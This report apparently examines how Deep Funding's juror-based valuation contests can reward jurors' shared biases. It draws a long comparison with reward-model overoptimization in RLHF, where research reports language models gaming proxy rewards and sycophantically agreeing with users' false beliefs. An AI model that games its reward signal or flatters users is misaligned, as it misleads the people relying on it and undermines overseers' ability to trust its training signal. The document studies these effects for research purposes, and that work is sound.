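Organisers can recruit new jurors after submissions close and ask them to judge the same kinds of pairs. Unlike holding out existing jurors, this ensures that no entrant has seen anything the new panel said, and it lets the organisers look for people outside the first panel's circle. If the winner loses its lead, it had learned judgments particular to the first panel, whereas a winner that keeps its lead had learned what the two panels have in common.

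The organisers could run an easy version of this test with the GG24 round by scoring the trial's 30 entries against the new jurors' verdicts on the 44 projects from the trial. But the new jurors saw recommendations that Niemerg had based on Gasquez's ranking, so entries that resemble that ranking would have an advantage. To avoid this bias, the test would have to use only verdicts from jurors who saw no recommendation.

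#### Change details that should not matter

The auditor gives the model the same pair of projects twice with one irrelevant difference, such as their order, their names or the tone of their descriptions. If a model values the wallet at 18 times the library, but at only 9 times when the auditor replaces both names with neutral labels and leaves the facts alone, then the names doubled the ratio.

The auditor should then make the same change for a group of jurors. If their answers also fall by half, the model has learned how jurors respond to a famous name. If the jurors' answers stay the same, the quirk is the model's own. A language model may recognise a project from its description, so a prediction that doesn't change is weaker evidence than one that does.

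This test needs the model itself, but competitors upload only a file of finished numbers. The GG24 organisers want future entrants to submit programs that can be reused in later rounds, which would also make the test possible. The organisers should decide which details are irrelevant before running it, because some, such as a project's number of users, may be good reasons to value the project.

#### Compare with a baseline that knows only jurors' habits

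For the dependency question, such a baseline could combine the order of the default values with the way juries typically divide credit. Saad Ayub, another entrant, found that in the three published projects the top dependency received 37% of the credit on average, the top three 70% and the top five 80%. The baseline would give those shares to the first five dependencies in the default order, without using any information about what they do. For comparisons between main projects, it could use the number of followers, the position in the list and the AI's recommendation.

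If the winner does only slightly better than the baseline, the organisers are mostly rewarding knowledge of the jury and its interface. If it does much better, it has also learned something else, which could be about the software or about the jury's subtler habits. A good baseline score may mean that jurors tend to keep the default order, or that the default order is right, so the organisers should read the result alongside the randomised-default experiment.

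Jurors' habits may explain many of their answers. For the originality question, Oleh RCL sorted the projects into 16 categories and scored each category by hand. The entrant reports a correlation of 0.9875 with the jury's answers. Oleh RCL did no formal fitting but rejected other ideas because they increased the error against those answers. If the correlation holds up on hidden verdicts, jurors were judging originality largely by type of project.

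#### Score on considered judgments

The last column of the table requires jurors to complete the considered-judgment procedure on a sample of pairs. For each pair, let *v* be the recorded multiplier, *c* the considered one and *x* the model's prediction. The auditor calculates

(ln *x* − ln *c*) / (ln *v* − ln *c*)

A result of 0 means the model predicted the considered judgment, and 1 means it predicted the recorded verdict, including its error. For the wallet and the library, *v* is 20 and *c* is 4. The competitor who submitted 18 gets 0.93, and the one who submitted 5 gets 0.14.

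The ratio is unstable when a juror hardly changed her answer, because the denominator is close to zero. The auditor should fit a straight line across many pairs that predicts ln *x* − ln *c* from ln *v* − ln *c*, and use its slope. A model can't predict the noise in a verdict, so even a model that has learned all of the shared bias will usually have a slope below 1. The auditor should compare the model's slope with that of the habits-only baseline.

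Jurors' time limits the size of this sample, because judging each pair may take an hour or more. If the aim is only to choose between finalists, the organisers can use the pairs on which the finalists' predictions differ most. Pairs on which the finalists agree can't help choose between them, even if all their predictions are wrong.

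## How this compares with reward-model overoptimization

Engineers who train chatbots faced a similar problem before Deep Funding began. They had people judge a small sample of answers, fitted a model to those judgments, and used it to score all the other answers. When they pushed hard for high scores from the model, the chatbot improved for a while and then got worse. This is *overoptimization*, which means pushing a proxy measure so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. Researchers have measured this effect much more precisely in chatbots than in funding contests, but only some of their results apply to contests.

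### Training a model on human ratings

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe three stages:

1. Engineers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare two of its answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those picks. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward.
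3. The engineers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 give 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if she picked the second.

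Deep Funding's fit also turns comparisons into scores, but it scores only projects that someone compared. A reward model calculates its score from an answer's text, so it can score answers nobody judged, including ones unlike any the raters saw.

In the third stage, engineers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original language model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers the original would rarely give.

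### An experiment with a model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Paying people to judge quality at every step would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

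They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes in small steps towards answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

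Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds for very small *d*, where its slope becomes infinite.

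#### Finding the peak

For best-of-*n*, the KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so the gains are in standard deviations.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
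| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero. This happens at *d* = α/2β = 2, where the gain is α²/4β = 1. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives about the same gain as choosing from six. In one caption, Gao and colleagues give α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. Using it as the maximum score here would give a gain of 2 instead of 1.

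For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β*d*. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = 2.72 and the gain is 1.36. The distances for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement.

#### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies had smaller values of β and reached higher peaks. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

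Deep Funding's trial collected about 650 verdicts, fewer than the threshold of 2,000. It does not apply directly, because a contest entry may only have to fit 45 scores or may start from a pretrained language model. But the threshold is consistent with Gasquez's experience in the trial, where models trained on GitHub statistics generalised poorly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, with *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*). The amount of data limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. Even an optimiser that used the comparisons perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the expected best of many random draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

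The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The formula predicts that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. If the limit is a shortage of comparisons, optimising harder does not help.

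Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when engineers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. With loose limits on KL divergence, quality as judged by GPT-4 peaked after a quarter of the training data. So overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model that someone could inspect and repair.

Gao and colleagues defined the gold model's labels as correct, so their curves show only the harm from a proxy failing to match those labels. They acknowledge that real labels can also differ from what people intend. Their experiment leaves out this second problem, which matters for a jury. In the 2023 version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they add that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization.

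### What reward models learn from raters

Length is one of the oldest examples. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their trained models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, who found that longer answers were over-represented among those raters chose. A reward model can learn from such data that length means quality. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in existing preference data were also more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

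In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models copy raters' habits or exaggerate them. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and the reward models disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

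The researchers then examined the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models had amplified this slight preference into a strong one. For sycophancy, they scored the flattering answer higher about as often as people chose it. The jargon result is an error in the proxy, and better data from the same raters could reduce it. The sycophancy result is closer to the shared bias of a jury, because the models reproduced what people chose.

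Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three chatbots as judges. The chatbots favoured the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Deep Funding competitors who ask a chatbot to imitate jurors may therefore introduce stronger biases than the jurors have.

These habits persisted in 2026. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one that led a public ranking:

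- **Confident style.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.
- **Agreement.** The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without a hint. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Length.** An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.
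- **Position.** Every model favoured some positions in a list of answers, with differences of 2% to 28%.

Most of these tests used questions with known answers, so the models' choices were clearly mistakes. Nobody can check a project's share of the credit for Ethereum in the same way. Confident style could still matter in Deep Funding, where a committee keeps the verdicts with strong written reasons, so a juror who admits to being unsure may lose her place to one who sounds certain.

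#### From a slight lean to near certainty

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimisation enlarges a bias that raters share. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can match the raters exactly, which rules out noise and lack of data as explanations. Under these assumptions, the average reward for agreeing with a user's mistake is higher than for correcting it whenever the average log-odds of the raters' choices favour agreement.

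If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than the correcting answer's. For a language model that originally agrees half the time, optimising with strength *t* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*t*. Although the raters' bias stays the same, the language model then agrees 60% of the time at *t* = 1, 88% at *t* = 5 and 98% at *t* = 10.

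Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user holds a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimisation therefore made the answers worse only where the average reward already favoured agreeing with the false belief.

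#### Attempts to remove the habits

Fein and colleagues reduced the length, confidence and position biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because agreeing is useful when the user is right, and the model represents that agreement in much the same way as agreement with a user who is wrong.

Replacing human raters with an AI model does not necessarily help either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the judgments of Gemma, Google's open AI model, which was following a written set of principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it. An explicit penalty for sycophancy substantially reduced the problem, even on kinds of text not in the training data.

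*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when engineers penalise one habit, optimisation shifts towards others that tend to accompany it, such as agreement and confident wording. It also cites a 2025 study in which removing the preference for length more than doubled the errors on questions where raters wanted a longer answer. An organiser who marked down famous projects would face similar risks. The penalty could hurt projects that are famous because they are useful, and the bias might move to another sign of status, such as polished documentation.

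### Contests and reward models compared

| | Reward-model training | Valuation contest |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Choices between answers, often many thousands | Verdicts on projects, often a few hundred |
| What stands in for considered judgment | A reward model, usually frozen while training continues | The verdicts and the reference weights fitted to them |
| What the optimiser does | Produces answers that earn high rewards | Predicts the verdicts |
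| What increases the pressure | More candidate answers or training steps | More competitors, and better ones |
| New human judgments | When engineers collect another batch | Every round |
| Likely result of extreme pressure | Unusual answers that exploit the proxy's errors | Accurate predictions of what jurors say, shared bias included |

Both methods extend a few human judgments to many unchecked cases and reward anything that predicts those judgments. The most important difference is that a competitor cannot gain by exaggerating the jury's preferences. If 60% of jurors prefer the wallet to the library, a good model of their choices predicts 60%, while a language model trained against the same preference could end up choosing the wallet 98% of the time.

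A contest can still produce a rise and fall as its competitors improve. Consider the project that deserves 10% but has an expected verdict of 14% because of shared bias. Suppose three competitors enter in successive rounds. The first knows little about software, the second knows a lot, and the third has studied the jury.

| Competitor | Aims at | Typical error | Expected squared distance from 14% | Expected squared distance from 10% |
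|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 5 points | 41 | 25 |
| Software expert | 10% | 2 points | 20 | 4 |
| Jury expert | 14% | 1 point | 1 | 17 |

Each competitor predicts the verdict better than the one before, but the estimate of the project's considered value improves and then gets worse. This decline has a limit, unlike the decline in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, which keep falling as optimisation continues, because even a perfect jury expert would be off by only the 4 points of the jurors' shared bias. If that bias is small, strong competitors do little damage.

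Ability also has a different effect. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. But in a contest, a more able competitor can usually predict the jury's bias more accurately. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so their curves may not describe more capable systems.

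### When projects adapt to the scorer

Competitors predict a project's value but cannot change the project, so the overoptimization curve applies instead to owners who change their projects to raise their scores. GG24 gives owners an opportunity to do this because the trial's winning model helped choose the projects and set the starting prices, so for a time it worked like a frozen reward model.

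An owner with a copy of such a model could use best-of-147 sampling by asking a chatbot for 147 descriptions of the project and submitting the one the model scores highest. Choosing among a few drafts may produce a clearer description that helps everyone judge the project, but choosing among more increasingly exploits the model's errors. Owners could also change the facts a model uses. One GG24 entry used the number of files in which a project uses each dependency, so a small library's developer could gain by persuading a project to import it in more files, even if the library became no more useful.

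Organisers can measure the problem before they reuse a winning model:

1. Write a fixed list of facts about each of several projects.
2. Ask a chatbot for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 descriptions based only on those facts.
3. At each number, let the winning model pick the description that leads it to give the project the highest value.
4. Show the chosen descriptions to different groups of new jurors.

Every description contains the same facts, so the model's valuation should barely change. Suppose it rises from 10% to 15% between the single description and the best of 1,000. In a pool of $350,000, the writing alone would earn the project an extra $17,500. New verdicts can expose the model's mistake if the jurors' answers stay near their starting point, but if those answers rise too, the descriptions also work on people.

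Freezing the project data before publishing the winning model would prevent owners from tuning their pages to the model in that round, but they could still prepare for the jurors, whose tastes they can learn from earlier verdicts. Buterin's example of a fraudster in a suit illustrates this kind of adaptation.

The curve also applies when competitors repeatedly query a fixed set of verdicts, as some did on the GG24 leaderboard. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Each upload gives a competitor another candidate to choose from, so upload limits keep *n*, the number of candidates, low.

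### What fresh verdicts correct

Engineers can also collect new ratings during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances from successive rounds add up. Splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds increases the gain by β*d* ln *k*. In the reinforcement learning example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30. They had not tested this formula, and they expected it to fail when rounds are too short.

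In the formula from "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization," new labels do not reduce the losses captured by α, such as the loss from selecting on noise. Luck inflates a contest winner's score in the same way. If a proxy's score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better than average. New labels also cannot correct a habit that the new raters share with the old ones. The experiment did not test this, because the gold model that supplied its labels was right by definition.

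A contest gets new verdicts every round. Suppose a model learned in the first round that projects with many followers receive high verdicts, and the owner of the 10% project bought followers until the model valued it at 20%. The next jurors never see follower counts, so their expected verdict is still 14%. Traders who notice can profit by selling the project's tokens until the price drops to 14%. The new verdicts therefore correct the model's 6-point error but not the jurors' 4-point bias. If the jury's interface showed follower counts, the purchase might impress the jurors too and increase their bias.

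Further rounds make the prediction of 14% more precise. With 25 verdicts from new jurors each round, a competitor's typical error in estimating the jurors' average answer would shrink from 1 point after one round to half a point after four and a quarter of a point after 16. But the expected squared distance between its estimate and the considered value would fall only from 17 to 16.25 and then 16.06. More verdicts from the same pool would therefore bring competitors closer to the jurors' average answer, while the project would still receive almost the same undeserved money.

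The choice of raters could affect the bias itself. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who also wrote the prompt are more likely to reward agreement, because they share any mistake it contains. Similarly, when maintainers in Deep Funding rate the dependencies they chose for their own projects, they may overrate a library for the same reason they picked it. The conjecture is untested, but organisers could check it by asking outside developers to rate a sample of the same dependencies and comparing the answers.

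## Rotating, hiding and reweighting jurors

Organisers who cannot put every juror through the considered-judgment procedure can still change who judges, what competitors know about the jurors and how they combine the verdicts. These changes work well against the leanings of individual jurors, but much less well against errors that most jurors share.

### A new, hidden panel each round

The simplest change is to draw different jurors every round and keep their names secret until the competitors have their money. An organiser could do this as follows:

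1. Recruit a pool of possible jurors and exclude anyone with a stake in the projects.
2. Draw the panel at random from the pool.
3. Keep the names sealed while competitors submit values or trade.
4. Pay the competitors, then publish the names, verdicts and written reasons.
5. Draw the next panel from people who have not just served.

If jurors can answer quickly, the organisers can draw them after trading closes, so there is no list to leak while the market is open. GG24 collected verdicts for months while its market was open, so hiding the panel there would require keeping a list of jurors secret. To prove later that they did not swap anyone, the organisers can publish the list's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a name. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise a trader who knows the 20 people in a pool could compute the hash of each of the 15,504 possible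 panels of five and find the match.

For the project that deserves 10%, the expected squared error of a panel's average is 16 from the shared bias plus 25 divided by the number of jurors, or 21 for a panel of five. Over ten rounds, the average of the panels' figures has these errors:

| Source of error | Same five jurors every round | Five new jurors every round |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 16 | 16 |
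| Juror-specific bias | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Noise | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Total | 18.12 | 16.5 |

Rotation removes nine-tenths of the error from juror-specific bias but none of the error from shared bias. It also reduces what competitors gain by studying the panel. With a fixed panel of five, knowing every juror's leaning lowers a competitor's expected loss from 5 to 3.2. If the organisers replace two of the five, the same knowledge lowers it only to 3.92. If they replace all five and the competitor keeps using the old leanings, its expected loss rises to 6.8, which is worse than the 5 it would expect if it ignored them.

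The gain shrinks when the pool is small. With panels of five, everyone in a pool of 20 has served after four rounds, and traders have seen all their verdicts. Traders can't tell who will sit next, but they can learn the average leaning of those 20 people, which would typically be about 0.7 points from the average of everyone who might have joined the pool. Rotating jurors within the pool doesn't remove that difference.

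The GG24 committee that decides which verdicts count does not rotate either, and *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* names its three members. If they find arguments about security more convincing than arguments about new users, that preference affects which verdicts they accept, whoever wrote them. Hiding the jurors does not hide this preference. The organisers could rotate the committee too, and publish the rejected verdicts with the accepted ones so auditors can see which projects the rejections hurt.

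Rotation reduces shared bias only if the new jurors come from a different population. Suppose half of a ten-person panel comes from the usual pool, which overrates the project by 4 points, and half from a group that underrates it by 2. The average bias falls from 4 points to 1, and the expected squared error from 18.5 to 3.5. But an organiser who doesn't know the direction of each group's bias could just as easily make the panel's bias worse. Comparing a sample of each group's verdicts with the group's considered judgments would show which way it errs.

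### What rotation costs

Rotation needs a steady supply of jurors, and Deep Funding has struggled to find them. The trial's 45 jurors came from a curated list of community members and took about nine months. For the next round, Niemerg opened Verdict to the public, and Buterin and an Ethereum Foundation account reposted the announcement. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports about 50 logins in roughly three months and about 20 people who finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers knew and had messaged personally. Nearly all the verdicts on dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who led the programme, met with a maintainer in person or on a call.

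The organisers ask each juror for ten comparisons and three originality scores. Each question takes 2 to 20 minutes, so the full set takes between 26 minutes and more than four hours. The only reward is social recognition, which secrecy delays. Niemerg concludes that motivation limits participation more than the interface does. He proposes requiring each of the 98 repositories to provide at least one person to complete the questions before it can receive money.

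That rule would probably produce enough jurors for several panels, and they would know the software. Each would also have a stake in the result, so the organisers would have to stop them judging their own projects and close rivals. Traders could guess many of the jurors' names, since a small project has few maintainers. The pool would lean towards people who write infrastructure and away from people who use or fund it, which could replace one shared bias with another.

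New jurors also lack practice, which Niemerg blames for part of the disagreement in the trial, and replacing the whole panel every round would repeat that problem. Replacing half the panel each time keeps some experienced jurors, but competitors can learn about those who stay.

Complete rotation also makes it hard to interpret changes between rounds. If a project's share rises from 3% to 5%, the project may have improved, community opinion may have shifted, or the new panel may like it more. Gasquez points out that a project can release a major version while a round is still running and that jurors' preferences change over time. Organisers can separate these causes by keeping a few jurors and a few pairs from one round to the next. If returning jurors give the same answers as before and new ones differ, the change in share is due more to the new panel than to changes in the projects.

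*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) treats this problem formally for AI systems, using a "sliding-window jury" that recruits new people at every step and drops those recruited too long ago. The jury's distance from the current population is at most the sum of the errors from misjudging each juror's preferences, having too few jurors, and relying on jurors whose views are out of date. If opinion moves by at most δ per round and the window covers ω rounds, the last error is at most (ω − 1)δ/2.

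The same reasoning applies to the 10% project. Suppose the organisers recruit five jurors per round, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 5 points, and average opinion can move by half a point per round.

| Rounds in the window | Typical sampling error | Greatest error from old verdicts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
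| 10 | 0.71 | 2.25 | 2.96 |

A three-round window is best here. But if the organisers publish the verdicts after each round and reuse them, competitors will know two-thirds of the verdicts that decide the next round. The organisers would have to withhold each verdict until it leaves the window, or ask the old jurors to answer again. Freedman's bound also measures the distance from what the population currently prefers, so a jury that tracked the population perfectly would still have all of the population's shared bias.

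### The case for public jurors

Gasquez argues that jurors need to be public so they can build reputations. Public jurors have a reason to judge carefully, and projects that lose money can see who judged them and check for conflicts of interest. A long record also lets an organiser see which jurors answer consistently, and a new anonymous juror has no such record.

It is hard to decide what should earn a juror a good reputation. Gasquez suggests, among other ideas, scoring jurors by how close they come to the final weights, though he notes that this favours average opinions. If the pool's average answer is 14%, a juror who has studied the project and says 10% gets a worse score than one who repeats the average. Jurors who care about their scores would then start to predict other jurors' answers, as the competitors already do. A better score would measure whether a juror gives the same answer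 when asked again and whether her answers agree with her own considered judgments.

He also suggests that people publicly vouch for jurors. A vouch would count for more if the person giving it is widely trusted, and for less if she vouches for many others. This would make it harder to fill a jury with fake accounts. But it may not widen the range of opinion, because people tend to vouch for those they agree with.

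An organiser can get most of both benefits by making the pool of jurors public and keeping the panel secret until after the payout. The organiser chooses the pool by reputation and draws the panel from it at random. Publishing the panel's names afterwards lets losing projects check for conflicts of interest. Competitors can still study everyone in the pool, so a larger pool gives more protection.

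### One verdict per question, or five

An organiser who can collect 300 verdicts must choose how many different pairs to ask about. Twenty-five jurors judging 12 pairs each could cover 300 different pairs once, or 60 pairs five times. The *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found a median time of 2.8 minutes per comparison among jurors judging Ethereum's direct dependencies. At that rate, 300 verdicts would take 14 hours. At GG24's estimate of 2 to 20 minutes per question, they would take 10 to 100 hours.

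Suppose an organiser uses the verdicts to choose between two competitors and calculates, for each verdict, how much more one competitor lost than the other. Suppose also that this gap has a standard deviation of 1 from pair to pair, because each competitor is better on some pairs, and a standard deviation of 2 between jurors who judge the same pair. If jurors' errors are independent, differences between jurors add 4/300 to the variance of the average gap over 300 verdicts. Differences between pairs add the sum of the squares of each pair's verdict count, divided by 300². When every pair gets the same number of verdicts, this equals 1 divided by the number of pairs. For the middle row of the table below, it is (240 × 1² + 20 × 3²)/300², or about 0.0047.

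| Use of 300 verdicts | Different pairs | Standard error of the average gap | Equivalent number of pairs judged once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair judged once | 300 | 0.129 | 300 |
| 240 pairs judged once, 20 judged by three jurors | 260 | 0.134 | 278 |
| Every pair judged by five jurors | 60 | 0.173 | 167 |

Judging every pair five times wastes almost half the budget for this purpose, because a fifth juror on one pair adds less than a first juror on a new pair. Repetition is even less suitable for fitting reference weights, because linking 98 projects on a single scale takes at least 97 different pairs, and 60 pairs are too few however many jurors judge each one.

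Asking several jurors the same question helps if someone will read the individual answers. Jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time. At that rate, a single juror would choose the project that most jurors prefer about 72% of the time, and a majority of five would choose it 86% of the time. If the natural logarithm of a single verdict has a standard deviation of 1.0, the verdict is typically off from the pool's average by a factor of 2.7, and the average of five is off by a factor of 1.6. With only one verdict per question, the organiser also can't measure disagreement directly.

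The middle design is a reasonable default. It gives up the equivalent of 22 verdicts, and its 20 repeated pairs estimate the spread between jurors to within about 11%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which studies AI judges, observes that when a judge reverses its verdict on two nearly equal items, this is ordinary noise that averages out, but a reversal on two very unequal items is strong evidence of a mistake. The organiser should therefore include some pairs that ought to be easy among the repeats, to find careless jurors.

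All these designs share one limit, because a sixth juror or a 301st pair from the same pool brings the same shared bias.

### Correcting for each juror's habits

Organisers can also adjust the verdicts after collecting them. Gasquez suggests doing so with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for jurors' biases. If θ₁ is the logarithm of the weight of the project shown first and θ₂ that of the second, the probability that a juror chooses the first is

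1 / (1 + e^−(γ(θ₁ − θ₂) + β))

The scale γ measures how strongly the juror responds to a difference between projects. The order effect β is positive if she favours the project she sees first. Statisticians developed the basic model to rank sports competitors, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) mentions a later version with a term for home advantage. The order effect works in the same way, with the first project in place of the home team.

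Suppose project A is worth 3 times project B. A juror with a scale of 1 and no order effect chooses A 75% of the time. With an order effect of 1, she chooses A 89% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 71%, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.4 instead of 3. This removes her preference for the first position but makes her seem less able to tell the projects apart.

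Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, found this effect in 65,208 judgments by AI judges. When two items are nearly equal, leaving out the order effect multiplies a judge's estimated sensitivity by about 1 − *D*², where *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good items than the second. A judge who picks the first 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and appears about 36% as sensitive as it is. On one dataset, adding the order effect moved a judge from 19th to 15th of 20 for sensitivity. An organiser who left out the order effect and dropped the three least sensitive judges would have wrongly dropped that one.

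Order effects probably matter less for Deep Funding's human jurors, since Gasquez found almost no position bias across the whole jury. But the jurors use very different scales. If one juror typically says 20 where the others say 3, the logarithms of her answers are about 2.7 times theirs, and dividing her logarithms by 2.7 would turn her 20 into about 3.

With a dozen verdicts per juror, that correction may be mostly noise. A hierarchical model pulls each juror's estimated scale towards the average, more strongly when she has given few verdicts. If the uncertainty in her estimate equals the spread of scales across jurors, the model corrects only half the difference in logarithms, and her 20 becomes about 6. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model on human annotators' answers to mental healthcare questions, to reduce overfitting while preserving differences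 between annotators.

#### A habit that every juror shares

No model of this kind can find a shared habit by comparing the jurors with one another. Suppose every juror adds 0.7 to the logged value of a famous project, which doubles the project's value. The model can fit the verdicts perfectly by raising θ for the famous projects by 0.7 and giving every juror a normal scale and no order effect. It would fit equally well if the projects really were worth twice as much, so more verdicts do not help tell the two cases apart.

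Liu and colleagues prove a related result for judges who may favour items from their own family. In a jury version, a wallet developer and a library developer compare their two projects, and each chooses the wallet half the time. The projects may be equally valuable and both jurors fair. The same verdicts would also be expected if the wallet were worth 2.7 times as much, the library developer overrated his own project by that factor, and the wallet developer underrated hers by the same factor.

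Liu and colleagues' model assumes that jurors who belong to neither family favour neither side, so those jurors can settle the matter. That assumption needs checking in a real jury, because outsiders may have heard of the wallet but not the library.

Weighting jurors by reliability can give a shared habit more influence. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that selects the AI judges with the highest predicted reliability for each item and weights their scores in proportion to that reliability. Three judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get 50%, 33% and 17% of the weight. If an organiser measured reliability by agreement with the majority, the one juror who had studied the library would get the least weight.

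A juror with different values would have the same problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) separates a judge's reliability from differences in preference and models only reliability. On a jury of eight founders and two security researchers, such a model would probably treat the researchers' consistent disagreement as error. Yeung and colleagues suggest prioritizing scores on which specialists and generalists agree. That is safer than following a single majority, unless both groups have learned the same thing from the same source, such as a default value on the screen.

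### The formula and the extreme juror

Changing the formula that combines the verdicts is an easy way to limit one juror's influence. Suppose ten jurors compare projects A and B. Seven say A is worth 2 times B, and two say B is worth 2 times A. The tenth says A is worth 2 times B in one case and 999 times B in the other. The table shows the fitted ratio of A to B, and A's share of the money if the two projects divide it.

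| Formula | Tenth juror says 2 | Tenth juror says 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on logarithms | 1.52 (60%) | 2.82 (74%) |
| Huber loss, δ = 1 | 1.56 (61%) | 1.73 (63%) |
| Absolute error on logarithms | 2.00 (67%) | 2.00 (67%) |
| Choices only, Bradley–Terry | 4.00 (80%) | 4.00 (80%) |

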